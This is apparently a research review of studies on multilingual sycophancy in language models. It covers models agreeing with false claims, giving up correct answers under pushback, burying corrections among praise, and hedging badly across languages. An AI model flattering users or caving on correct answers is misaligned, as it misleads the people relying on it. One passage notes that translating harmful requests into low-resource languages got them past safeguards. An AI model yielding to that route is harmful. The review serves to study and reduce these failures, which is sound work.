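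Language can also invoke a culture. People in the Netherlands and Belgium wrote most of the Dutch text that models learn from, so a model writing Dutch may imitate their manners and opinions even if the prompt never mentions them. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad, 2026) cites earlier work in which GPT models criticized China more in English than in Chinese, and the reverse on American topics.

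However, changing the language also changes how accurate a model is. About 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English, and models still tend to be less accurate in languages with less training text. A model may therefore fail to object to a false claim because it lacks the information needed to identify the error. Safety training is also less thorough in languages other than English. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) cite studies in which translating a harmful request into a language with little training data got it past safeguards designed mainly for English.

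If a model agrees more in Hindi than in English, the cause is hard to identify. Researchers usually class Hindi speakers as high-context, so the model may be imitating polite speakers. But models have also seen much less Hindi than English, so the model may not notice the error, or may lack the training that makes it object in English.

### Hindi with and without cultural rewriting

Sattigeri (2026), in *Extending Beacon to Hindi*, tried to separate these causes. In Beacon, an English test of sycophancy, a model reads a user's claim and question, then chooses between two ready-made replies, one of which goes along with the user. Sattigeri used 50 such prompts about facts, opinions and advice. In one, the user wants to put all their money into one company's shares. The prompts came in English, in a literal Hindi translation, and in Hindi rewritten to fit the culture better.

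Four small models all chose the sycophantic reply more often in the rewritten Hindi than in English:

| Model | English | Culturally adapted Hindi | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-Coder 7B | 0% | 16% | 16 |
| Mistral 7B | 4% | 18% | 14 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8% | 21.7% | 13.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4% | 16% | 12 |

The difference was statistically significant in every model except Llama. Llama's 21.7% can't be a share of 50 prompts, and the paper's breakdown by topic gives 10 out of 50, or 20%.

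Qwen was the only model that also answered the literal translations, and it chose the sycophantic reply for 2% of them. By this measure, translation accounted for 2 of the 16 points and the cultural rewriting for the other 14. Without the literal translations, which change the language but keep the content, the whole gap would have looked like an effect of Hindi. If Qwen had agreed because its Hindi was weak or its Hindi safety training was thin, it should have agreed more often on the literal translations too.

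But 14 points represents only seven prompts, and the margin of error runs from 4 to 26 points. The result also comes from one model that specializes in programming.

The rewriting is a bigger problem, because many of the changes had little to do with India. Several turned "I think" into the more formal "I believe", which also makes the user sound more certain. One made the user more casual, and another only swapped in a synonym. *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* (Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi, 2026) found that a sophisticated tone made some models defer more than a claim of expertise did, so Qwen may have been reacting to formality. In some of the published examples, the English user already says "I believe" and the literal Hindi softens this to "I think", which could have made the literal version easier to disagree with.

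A fourth version, with the rewritten prompts translated back into English, would help. If Qwen agreed with those too, the wording would be enough to explain the result, without Hindi or Indian culture.

Some of the prompts are also poor tests of sycophancy. In one, the user correctly thinks India has 28 states, but the model counts as sycophantic if it picks the reply with "only 28 states" over one that adds the eight union territories. Sattigeri reports that human annotators agreed with the answer key 78% to 84% of the time. But the agreement figure for each model is exactly 100% minus its sycophancy rate, so it doesn't look like an independent check.

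### Thirty-eight languages

Shah and colleagues tested six open models in 38 languages, using 150 prompts for each of 33 topics, from diets to illegal activities. In one prompt, a user who plans to hide money from the tax office asks the model to agree that taxation is basically theft.

The models didn't write anything. The researchers had two fixed replies to each prompt, one agreeing with the user and one not, and calculated how likely each model was to produce them. A reply's score was an average over its pieces (words or parts of words):

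score = average of log P(piece, given the prompt and the earlier pieces)

Averaging keeps a long reply from losing just because it has more pieces. If the agreeing reply scored higher, the answer counted as sycophantic.

The researchers sorted the languages into three tiers by how much training text exists. English, Dutch, German and Japanese are in the top tier. The middle tier is mostly South Asian languages, including Hindi and Tamil. The bottom tier has five languages, including Khmer and Lao, that hardly appear in the data developers use to teach models to follow instructions.

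| Model | Top tier (19 languages) | Middle tier (14) | Bottom tier (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model agreed with users most often in the bottom tier, but the middle tier is more informative about culture. Mistral agreed 25 points more often there than in the top tier, while Sarvam-M, a model specialized in Indian languages, agreed slightly less often. Training explains this difference much better than culture does. Tamil speakers have the same manners whichever model someone uses, so their manners can't explain why the gap disappears in Sarvam-M. If anything, a model trained on more Indian text should be better at imitating Indian politeness.

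It is less clear which part of training matters. Shah and colleagues emphasize how models split words, because general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen agreed more in languages whose words they break into more pieces. But those languages also tend to have less training text, so the correlation can't separate the two effects.

Confusion may also account for some of the increase. A model that couldn't read Lao might pick the agreeing reply about half the time, and four of the six models scored between 45% and 57% in the bottom tier. Confusion probably isn't the whole explanation, since several models agreed with prompts on safety-critical topics more than 70% of the time in languages such as Khmer and Lao. Even in those cases, the agreeing replies may have had an advantage, because in the published examples they tend to repeat more of the user's words, which makes them easier to predict.

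We can't tell from the tiers whether directness matters, because Dutch and German share the top tier with Japanese, Korean and Thai. The researchers found that language family and script improved their predictions in all six models. But the study's 38 languages span ten families and 18 scripts, so adding these variables would improve the fit almost regardless of the cause.

### The order changes with the model

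Aldahlawi and colleagues compared fewer languages but reported each one separately. They took 353 opinions about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism from tweets, and asked three older commercial models whether they agreed, disagreed or were neutral. The models agreed with this share of the opinions:

| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |
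| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |

The effect of language was small to moderate. Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two variables are associated on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.21 for Claude, 0.27 for GPT and 0.35 for Gemini.

Neither directness nor the amount of training text explains the order well. Spanish and Portuguese are closely related and come from neighboring countries, yet Gemini agreed with 35% of the opinions in Spanish and only 2% in Portuguese. Portuguese has far less training text than English, but GPT and Gemini agreed less often in Portuguese than in English.

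Agreement rates can also be misleading on their own. Claude agreed more often in Arabic than in English, but it also disagreed more often (27% versus 4%), so it was less neutral overall. GPT's results look more like deference, since it didn't disagree with any opinions in Arabic.

Culture may affect these answers through the opinions common in it rather than through politeness. The opinions that a model accepted only in Chinese were mostly against feminism, against abortion or in favor of atheism, while those it accepted only in Arabic were mostly against feminism or abortion. Politeness alone wouldn't make a model agree so selectively. The prompts also attributed every opinion to "one of my friends", so agreeing didn't necessarily flatter the user. And some of the opinions, such as the view that men and women should have equal rights, deserve agreement.

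### Checking what the model knew first

When a model gives in, it may be abandoning an answer it knew or one it had only guessed. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) separated these cases by asking factual multiple-choice questions and then challenging the answers. Some challenges were blunt ("That is incorrect"), while others mentioned that most people disagreed or appealed to the model's sympathy. None suggested a different answer.

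The next table shows how often the models changed an answer that had been *correct*. The first figure in each cell is for questions about common misconceptions and the second is for general knowledge:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 51% / 68% | 64% / 63% | 26% / 25% |
| Spanish | 46% / 69% | 30% / 40% | 19% / 14% |
| French | 47% / 61% | 46% / 51% | 24% / 23% |
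| Russian | 53% / 73% | 39% / 44% | 16% / 22% |
| Chinese | 48% / 61% | 22% / 32% | 20% / 27% |
| Japanese | 47% / 51% | 10% / 25% | 23% / 30% |

Models gave in more in English than in Japanese in five of the six comparisons, and three of those differences are too large to attribute to chance. If models picked up directness from a language and it made them keep their answers, they should have given in less in English. Qwen abandoned 64% of its correct answers about misconceptions in English and only 10% in Japanese. The exception was GPT-5.4 mini on general knowledge, which gave in about 5 points more in Japanese, a difference within the margin of error.

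A lack of knowledge doesn't explain this order either. Qwen was most accurate in English and least accurate in Japanese. Across the six languages, all three models tended to give in more where they were more accurate, although a more careful statistical analysis found only limited evidence for this link.

Checking whether the first answer was correct greatly changed what the results meant. On misconceptions, Llama changed its answer in about 65% of trials. It changed a wrong answer in 41% of trials and gave up a correct one in only 23%. When a model changed a wrong answer, it switched to the right one about 40% to 45% of the time. Counting every change as sycophancy would have marked those improvements as failures.

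Each language had only 100 questions per test, and a model can get a multiple-choice question right by guessing, so the separation isn't perfect. Still, asking for reasoning may be an easier remedy than switching languages. Brief reasoning in English before the final answer reduced the rate of abandoned correct answers by 16 to 34 points, depending on the model and test. Step-by-step reasoning in the question's own language reduced it by 13 to 33 points, so most of the benefit probably came from the reasoning and not from English.

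### When Hindi seems to produce more corrections

Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report a result in *Safer in Translation?* that appears to contradict the Hindi Beacon test. They had translators put 500 questions about cancer into five Indian languages. Each question contained a false assumption that a good answer had to point out. GPT-4o did so for 84.5% of the questions in Hindi, compared with 5.8% in English.

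Palnitkar and colleagues warn that the two figures behind this large gap aren't directly comparable. They took the English figure from the original benchmark, which used a slightly larger set of 585 questions, and didn't run the English questions again. The benchmark's designers also wrote the English questions to trip models up, and translation may have made the false assumptions easier to notice, even though the translators tried to keep them implicit. GPT-4o graded the answers in every language, including its own answers, using English instructions.

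The comparisons among the Indian languages are more reliable, because the same procedure produced all of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 47.5% of the false assumptions in Hindi but only 10% in Tamil, while GPT-4o corrected about 85% in both. Palnitkar and colleagues think the grammar of these languages makes it easier to reject an assumption. But both models were tested on the same Tamil grammar, so the improvement seems more likely to come from GPT-4o being more capable. Every question contained a false assumption, so the test can't show whether GPT-4o would also have objected to true ones.

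### Directness or training data?

The amount of training data best explains the large differences. Most models agree more in languages that were rare in their training data, and the gap shrinks when developers train a model for those languages. Among widely used languages, the amount of data often fails to explain the differences, as with Qwen in English, and directness explains them no better. The most likely remaining cause is how each developer trained its model, because one model can agree most in a language where another agrees least.

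Culture may have more influence on how a model words a correction. *Pushback in a Haystack* found that four of seven models were less likely to refute errors explicitly in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba than in English, which fits Hall's distinction between high-context and low-context cultures. But models have also seen less text in all three languages than in English, so this comparison has the same weakness.

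Testers could partly separate the two explanations by comparing countries that share a language. Maraia and colleagues found significant differences in sycophancy between regional variants of Spanish and between variants of Portuguese, and they suggest that models absorb local norms. The variants also differ in how much text exists in each, so a fair test would have to choose them carefully. For example, Uruguayans make more tentative requests than Spaniards. If a model knew the same facts in both kinds of Spanish but gave in more to a Uruguayan user, that would be better evidence for the cultural explanation than a comparison of Hindi with English.

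Dutch would be a good test because the two explanations make opposite predictions for it, whereas both predict more agreement in Hindi than in English. Models have seen much less Dutch than English, which would make them agree more in Dutch, but the Dutch have a reputation for being more direct, which would make them agree less. A tester could choose claims that a model judges correctly in both Dutch and English when nobody is pressing it, then have a user assert the false ones and deny the true ones. If the model went along with the user less often in Dutch, the translator idea would have some support. Won and Hu's experiment gives little reason to expect this, since models answering in Dutch, German or Swedish recommended confrontation exactly as often as they did in English.

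## Do indirect and hedged corrections get through to readers?

A correction only helps if the reader notices and believes it. If readers often miss gentle corrections, a prompt that makes a model blunter could be useful even if the model catches no more errors than before. *Pushback in a Haystack* studied how models word their corrections in five languages and what people believe after reading them.

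### How models word a correction

The researchers started with 179 exam questions in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba, on subjects from astronomy to law. They turned the wrong answers into false statements and the right answers into true ones. For example, a question about which country has Beijing as its capital would yield the false statement that Beijing is the capital of Japan.

Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received these statements in three kinds of request. In the first, the user asked whether the statement was true. In the second, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms related to the statement. In the third, a professor asked for academic papers about it. The student and the professor did not ask whether the statement was true, so the model had to raise the problem itself.

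Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then marked every phrase in the answers that passed judgment on the statement:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Explicit refutation | "there is an error" (from German) |
| Indirect pushback | "I would like to correct one small thing" (from Hindi) |
| Praise | "excellent and insightful" |
| Confirmation | "validates your finding" |

The models objected in 65.3% of their answers to students and professors. Most models objected less often than when someone asked them directly whether the statement was true, so they sometimes did not point out errors they could recognize. They also objected less when the user got the statement from a textbook than when it came from a friend.

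Even when a model objected, the objection was easy to miss. The answers averaged about 47 lines, only two or three of which contained pushback. In 29.4% of answers, the models mixed pushback with praise or confirmation, usually putting the agreeable part first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its answers.

In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the answers that pushed back did so only indirectly. This indirectness fits the idea of high-context cultures better than the models' praise does. Five of the seven models praised users most in Hindi, although research on people describes compliments as common in American English and praise as more restrained in South Asia.

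"Indirect pushback" is also a broad label that covers phrases many readers wouldn't find evasive, such as "however", "contrary to" and "the accurate answer is actually". Gemini agreed with human annotators less on this label (0.55 to 0.69) than on explicit refutation (0.75 to 0.86), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The differences between languages are therefore less certain than the overall pattern.

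The labels could also mislead someone testing a Dutch prompt. An answer that gave the right fact without commenting on the user's statement didn't count as pushback. A terse persona that wrote only "Beijing is the capital of China" might therefore score worse than a wordy assistant that called the user's claim "somewhat controversial".

### What readers believed afterward

For the second part, the researchers recruited 100 native speakers each of English, German and Chinese. They told participants that the task was to judge the quality of search terms suggested by an AI. Each person rated how accurate a statement was, read a model's answer to a student who had mentioned it, picked the three best search terms, and rated the statement again. Everyone saw five statements, all false.

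The researchers randomly assigned each person to one kind of answer: explicit refutation, indirect pushback alone, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably made people more doubtful of the false statements. This table shows how often they rated a statement as somewhat or very inaccurate after reading the answer:

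| Kind of answer | English speakers | German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect pushback alone | 28.7% | 28.6% |
| Explicit refutation | 46.7% | 43.8% |

Plain wording seems to help, but more than half of the ratings still didn't mark the statement as inaccurate. Participants were looking for search terms in long, technical answers, so many may have skimmed past the correction. A real student might do the same, or might read more carefully because of the exam.

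The comparison also exaggerates the effect of directness alone. The explicit answers had to contain several refuting phrases and could include indirect ones too, while the answers with only indirect pushback had at most two lines of it. Readers of the explicit answers therefore had more chances to notice the correction. The answers also came from different models and may have differed in other ways. A more informative test would change only one sentence in a single answer, from "this may be an oversimplification" to "this is false".

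Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only answers that began with affirmation and followed it with indirect pushback significantly changed beliefs. This difference could be due to the study's design, because the researchers used different statements and answers in each language and the Chinese speakers had more education. It could also be due to chance, since only about 25 people in each language read each kind of answer. The result is therefore weak evidence that Chinese speakers respond better to tactful criticism, which would be a reason not to give them a blunt persona.

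### Starting the answer with "Wait a minute"

The two Qwen models in the study pushed back against students and professors almost as readily as they did when someone asked them to check a statement. Over 95% of the reasoning traces these models wrote before answering contained the word "wait", compared with 17.6% for Mistral Small 4, 5.9% for Gemma 4 E4B and 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

That suggested trying a technique from *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026), in which the researchers started the model's answer with "Wait a minute" and let the model continue. Like an opening "No", these words make an objection likely to follow.

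The test covered 500 requests per model and language, using both the English phrase and translations such as "Warten Sie einen Moment". Both versions could increase pushback against false statements. In English, some models objected as often as they did when asked directly whether a statement was true. The phrase also reduced praise and indirect wording, though it didn't always eliminate them.

However, some models also began to object to true statements more often, so part of the improvement came from objecting more in general. Still, three words that don't mention a nationality produced much of what people want from a Dutch prompt. Users could ask a model to begin its answers with those words, but the researchers added the words themselves and didn't test whether asking for them works.

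### The same hedge in two languages

Readers also have to work out how sure the model is. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models from 2024 the same 7,494 multiple-choice questions in five languages. Each prompt included sample answers with phrases such as "It's definitely D" and "It might be B", so that the models would also indicate how confident they were. Native or advanced speakers then rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong.

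| Language | GPT-4o's choice of phrases | Wrong answers among those with strong phrases |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42% strong | 11% |
| French | 91% moderate or strong | 16% |
| German | 53% strong | 15% |
| Japanese | 59% weak | 15% |
| Mandarin | 80% strong | 18% |

These choices match linguists' reports that people hedge more in Japanese and express more certainty in German and Mandarin. But GPT-4o was overconfident in every language. People had rated a phrase as strong only if it conveyed near-total certainty, yet GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used strong phrases than when it used weaker ones. The two Llama models in the study were about equally accurate whether they sounded sure or not, so readers could learn almost nothing from their hedges.

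GPT-4o was more likely to sound certain in Mandarin than in any of the other four languages, while *Pushback in a Haystack* found that models writing in Chinese mostly corrected users indirectly. The two studies used different models, but they suggest that a model can sound very sure of its own answers and still correct the user's mistakes indirectly.

When asked to express its confidence, however, GPT-4o included a suitable phrase in only 29% of its English answers and 23% of its Mandarin ones. Rathi and colleagues left out the rest, so the table covers a minority of the model's answers in those two languages.

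Rathi and colleagues then tested how readers use these phrases. They recruited three groups of 45 bilingual people, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions, such as what the capital of Malawi is, with only the beginning of an AI's reply ("It is most likely…"). They chose whether to use the AI's answer or look it up later. Everyone did this in both of their languages, so differences between the languages can't simply come from some people being more trusting.

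People relied more on all three kinds of phrases, including the weak ones, in Japanese than in English. They relied on weak and moderate phrases about as much in German and French as in English. Models' extra hedges in Japanese therefore don't necessarily protect readers, because readers tend to discount them.

Strong phrases were also riskier in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues estimated how often a reader would accept a wrong answer that sounded certain:

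risk = share of certain-sounding answers that readers rely on × share of those answers that are wrong

For GPT-4o, this gives about 12% in Japanese (0.789 × 0.149) and about 7% in English (0.663 × 0.113). The calculation assumes that readers are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers, which is reasonable for questions they can't answer themselves.

Discounting Japanese hedges can make sense. The Japanese phrase *to omou* means roughly "I think", and Japanese speakers use such phrases routinely. Imagine two groups of speakers who each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. One group says "I think" mainly when unsure, and the other says it most of the time. These numbers are invented:

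| | Speakers who rarely hedge | Speakers who usually hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with "I think" | 8 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Wrong answers with "I think" | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Chance that an answer with "I think" is right | 8 of 20 (40%) | 48 of 64 (75%) |

A listener should give an answer an 80% chance of being right before hearing how the speaker words it. If a speaker from the first group says "I think", that chance falls to 40%, and the listener should probably look the answer up. If the speaker is from the second group, it falls only to 75%, so ignoring the phrase does little harm.

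Readers can misjudge a writer's confidence when the two have different hedging habits. If a model writes in Japanese but says "I think" only when it is unsure, a Japanese reader may think it is 75% confident when it is only 40% confident. A literal translation could cause the same kind of mistake, because it keeps the words but doesn't show how often speakers of the original language use them. Someone who has a model work in Dutch and reads the answers in English might therefore misjudge the model's confidence.

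### When the blunt answer is wrong

When a prompt removes hedges from an answer, readers tend to take the answer as certain. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had 25 people in the United States decide whether to rely on an AI called Marvin for questions about capital cities. Participants relied on plain answers, such as "The answer is…", nearly 90% of the time, as they did on answers with phrases such as "I'm certain it's". They relied on hedged answers only about 10% of the time.

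If people treated corrections the same way, the wording would make a great difference. Suppose a model makes 100 corrections, of which 80 are right and 20 are mistaken:

| Wording | Right corrections accepted | Mistaken corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All plain | 72 | 18 |
| All hedged | 8 | 2 |
| Plain when right, hedged when mistaken | 72 | 2 |

Plain wording makes readers accept far more of a model's correct corrections, but also far more of its mistaken ones. Ideally, a model would hedge only the mistaken ones. It can't always know which those are, but a well-calibrated model can come closer to this ideal. A Dutch prompt would help if it removed hedges from corrections the model has good reason to be sure of. If it removed every hedge, readers would also lose the warnings about corrections that may be wrong.

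To see what happens over time, Zhou and colleagues also had new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds with Marvin. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and they learned after each round whether they had chosen well. For one group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with great certainty during the first 20 rounds. For another, it hedged five right answers during those rounds. In all the other rounds, its wording reliably indicated whether the answer was right.

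Needless hedging led to more wrong choices at first. People chose correctly in 66% of the early rounds when Marvin was underconfident, compared with 76% when it was overconfident. But the effect of overconfidence lasted longer. Once Marvin's wording became reliable, people who had started with the underconfident version chose correctly 98% of the time, compared with 86% for those who had started with the overconfident one. If this also applies to chatbots in everyday use, a persona that is blunt and sometimes wrong could leave users less able to judge its later answers.

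Models may already hedge too little. Zhou and colleagues found that an open reward model, a program that scores answers during training, gave plain answers an average score of 4.03 and hedged answers −1.86. The models they tested, all from 2023 or earlier, rarely expressed uncertainty unless a prompt asked them to. When they expressed certainty, they were wrong 47% of the time. Newer models make fewer errors, but wording guesses and facts alike would still be a problem. A persona that discourages hedging could make this problem worse, even as it makes the model's corrections clearer.

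### Friendly wording with a clear verdict

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more neutral tone would make sycophantic advice less harmful. They asked 804 people to imagine being in one of four personal conflicts taken from a forum where readers vote on who is at fault. In all four, readers had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong.

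Participants then read an AI's reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. Each reply came in a neutral, machine-like version and a friendly one. GPT-4o wrote the friendly versions by keeping the content and adopting the tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there" and "I'm here for you", according to a 2025 preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues.

People who read a sycophantic reply saying they had done nothing wrong rated themselves about two points higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were, and were about 28% less willing to apologize or make amends. Whether the reply's tone was friendly or neutral had no significant effect on either result. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changes of style are unlikely to solve the problem of sycophancy.

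*Pushback in a Haystack* did find that wording affected what people believed, but it compared answers that rejected the user's claim more or less clearly. Cheng and colleagues instead made the reply friendlier without changing its verdict. Together, the results suggest that a correction needs a clear verdict more than a stern tone, so a model can be friendly and still tell someone "You are in the wrong".

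Cheng and colleagues didn't test a rude or very blunt voice, which might have had a different effect from a neutral one. They also studied moral judgments, and people may react differently when a model corrects a factual error.

The preprint's estimates suggest that when an AI criticized people, a friendly tone slightly increased their trust in its morals. A persona that drops all friendliness could therefore lose some of that trust without making its criticism any more convincing.

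Removing flattery could also make sycophancy harder to notice. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. They became more skeptical when the chatbot complimented them and changed its opinion to match theirs, but reacted differently when it left out the compliments. If a prompt to answer like a Dutch person removed a model's compliments but not its tendency to give in, users might lose one sign that it was only trying to please them.

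## Do nationality prompts reflect real people or stereotypes?

A model that plays a Dutch person could be imitating how Dutch people behave, or only what others believe about them. Projects such as the World Values Survey have asked people in many countries the same questions about trust, religion, abortion and national pride. Researchers can put those questions to a model hundreds of times under a nationality prompt, treat its answers as a simulated population, and compare them with the answers real people gave.

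A simulated population can differ from the real one in its average, its variety, or its gap from other populations. Suppose a survey asks people to rate, from 1 to 5, how readily they correct a friend's mistakes. In this invented example, real Dutch people average 3.5, real Japanese people average 3.0, and both groups use the whole scale. The model gets the average wrong if its simulated Dutch people average 2. It loses variety if nearly all its simulated Dutch people answer 3 or 4. It produces a caricature if the gap between the two countries grows from half a point to two points, and it flattens the difference if the countries become too similar.

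### How much do models exaggerate?

In *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) had four open models play 300 people from each of several countries. The simplest of their three methods was a plain nationality prompt that told the model it was "an average human being" born and living in the country. The simulated people answered six questions about values and a 50-item personality questionnaire. The researchers compared the answers about values with those of real people from six countries, including Germany, India and the United States, and the personality answers with those of real people from Argentina, Australia and India.

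For each question, the researchers averaged the countries' answers together and measured how far each country was from that average. Their measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap at all. They then compared the simulated countries with the real ones:

ratio = average divergence of simulated countries ÷ average divergence of real countries

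A ratio above 100% indicates caricature and a ratio below 100% indicates flattening. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 40% in another agree with a statement. The average is 50%, and each country's divergence from it is about 0.0073. If 70% and 30% of a model's simulated people agree, the divergence is 0.0303 and the ratio is about 415%. If 55% and 45% agree, the divergence is 0.0018 and the ratio is about 25%. Doubling the gap between countries roughly quadruples the ratio, so the percentages make the model's errors look larger than they are.

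This table compares the plain nationality prompt with a method that gave each simulated person a detailed profile:

| Model | Values, country only | Values, detailed profile | Personality, country only | Personality, detailed profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 289% | 16% | 389% | 32% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 461% | 28% | 384% | 35% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 439% | 27% | 501% | 31% |
| Llama 2 13B | 184% | 14% | 265% | 59% |

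The plain prompt exaggerated the differences between countries in all four models. In 33 of 36 combinations of country and model, the divergence was more than 1.5 times the human figure. Germany is the closest of these countries to the Netherlands. Both Qwen models placed Germans about six times as far from the average as real Germans are, while Gemma placed them about 1.4 times as far.

The detailed profiles had the reverse problem. They listed many details, such as a person's age, job, religion, politics and hobbies, but the researchers drew these from the same pool for every country. A simulated Kenyan and a simulated German could therefore share almost everything except their country, so it isn't surprising that their answers were similar. A third method, based on short character sketches, fell in between, with ratios from 44% to 99%. The detailed profiles mostly scored better on standard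 accuracy measures, so a tester who only compared each country's simulated answers with its own survey results could easily miss that the differences between countries had shrunk.

Some of the caricature probably comes from a lack of variety. All 300 simulated Germans started from the same sentence, a request for an average person. If every simulated German answered 3 and every simulated Indian answered 4, the divergence would be very large because their answers wouldn't overlap, even though the averages would be only one point apart.

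The ratio also measures only the size of the differences, so it would stay the same if the simulated Germans and Indians swapped all their answers. Chae and colleagues have therefore shown that a plain nationality prompt can exaggerate the differences between countries, but not that the exaggeration follows popular stereotypes.

### Averages that fall short

Newer models have similar problems. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tested models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on ten populations, from Ghana and Jordan to Sweden and the United Kingdom. When they asked one of the models to answer as a typical person, the values in its answers resembled those of Catholic European countries. Naming a country moved the answers toward that country's real average, but consistently not all the way. The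 answers also varied much less than real people's.

Models can place two countries' averages too close together and still exaggerate the difference between their people, because the simulated answers vary too little within each country. For example, real people in two countries might average 3 and 8 on a ten-point scale, with answers spread widely around both numbers. If every simulated person in the first country answers 4 and every one in the second answers 7, the averages are too close together. But the two simulated groups share no answers, so they look more different than the real countries do.

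Abels and colleagues got more accurate averages by describing people's values. They turned some of each real survey respondent's answers into short descriptions of that person's beliefs, then had models answer other questions as that person. This reduced the error for most models and countries, especially for countries that are rare in training data. Adding the person's nationality to these descriptions made only a modest difference.

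The simulated people were still too alike, so the researchers adjusted the probability of each answer, r:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × e^(βr)

Setting T above 1 spreads the answers out. That alone would pull the average toward the middle of the scale, so the researchers chose β to keep the average where it was. The adjusted answers varied about as much as real people's.

This correction works on a whole population, so it doesn't help someone talking to a single Dutch persona. That user will probably get much the same persona in every conversation, although real Dutch people range from tactful to rude.

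### What earlier models got right

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2024) placed OpenAI's GPT models on a map of values covering 112 countries and territories. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from a focus on survival to a focus on self-expression. The researchers named a country in the prompt, which they called "cultural prompting", and measured how far the model's answers were from that country's position on the map. Cultural prompting reduced the distance but didn't eliminate it.

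Kwok, Bravansky and Griffin's *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model* (2024) reports one of the few experiments with simulated Dutch people. GPT-3.5 played 7,286 participants from an earlier experiment in 15 countries. Each prompt was a half-completed questionnaire with a real participant's details, followed by a news article predicting economic trouble. Some versions of the article blamed politicians, immigrants or both. Answering as the participant, the model rated how convincing the article was and how ready they felt to take action.

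The researchers calculated how far each country's participants were above or below the overall average. When the questionnaire left out the country, the simulated countries were on the same side of the average as the real ones 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. When it included the country, this rose to 70%.

But the differences were usually much too small. Real Dutch participants were 0.40 points less ready to act than average on a seven-point scale, while simulated ones were only 0.04 points less ready. Of the 30 country differences that Kwok and colleagues estimated, 26 were smaller in GPT-3.5 than in people. The model flattened national differences even though the prompts named the country. This fits the later finding about detailed profiles, because these prompts also gave the model a lot of other information. A Dutch label might similarly have less effect in a long prompt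 like the one from the Effective Altruism Forum than in the one-line prompt from Hacker News.

Kwok and colleagues also wrote each prompt in the participant's native language. The simulated countries then matched the real ones no better than chance, even though the prompt still named the country. They concluded that the language "makes a difference, but not the correct difference".

Language mattered slightly more in a broader comparison, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), for which Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested ten models in 11 languages on 63 questions from two surveys of values. Both the language and an explicit request to take a country's perspective affected the answers, but the request brought them closer to real people's answers than the language did. Using both worked no better than making the request in English. Someone who wants Dutch opinions therefore has little reason to translate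 the prompt into Dutch, though the surveys don't show whether the same is true of Dutch manners.

### Manners in emails

A model could answer a survey like a Japanese person and still write emails like an American. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025) tested manners directly by having GPT-4.5 translate five emails from English into Japanese. In each email, an American employee wrote to a supervisor to make a request, refuse an invitation, disagree, apologize or say thank you.

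One prompt asked only for a translation. Another described the supervisor as Japanese, assigned the model the role of an expert in Japanese business etiquette and asked for a polite tone. The last added a list of Japanese norms, including that communication is often indirect and that people avoid direct refusals.

The researchers analyzed the emails with House and Kádár's coding scheme, which grew out of the speech act project. The two prompts about Japan changed many details. Surnames replaced first names, and intensifying words, mostly in apologies and thanks, rose from 7 in the plain translations to 12. But directness hardly changed, even when the prompt described Japanese communication as indirect. The researchers could rate only four to six phrases in each set of emails for directness, so they could have missed a modest change. Still, the prompts evidently changed the visible signs of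 politeness in GPT-4.5's emails more than how plainly the emails made a point. A Dutch prompt could similarly remove greetings and apologies but leave the criticism as vague as before.

Fifty native Japanese speakers rated how appropriate the emails were on a seven-point scale. The plain translations averaged 5.52, those for a Japanese supervisor 5.72, and those with the list of norms 5.83. The last two scores didn't differ reliably, so describing the norms added little to the shorter prompt.

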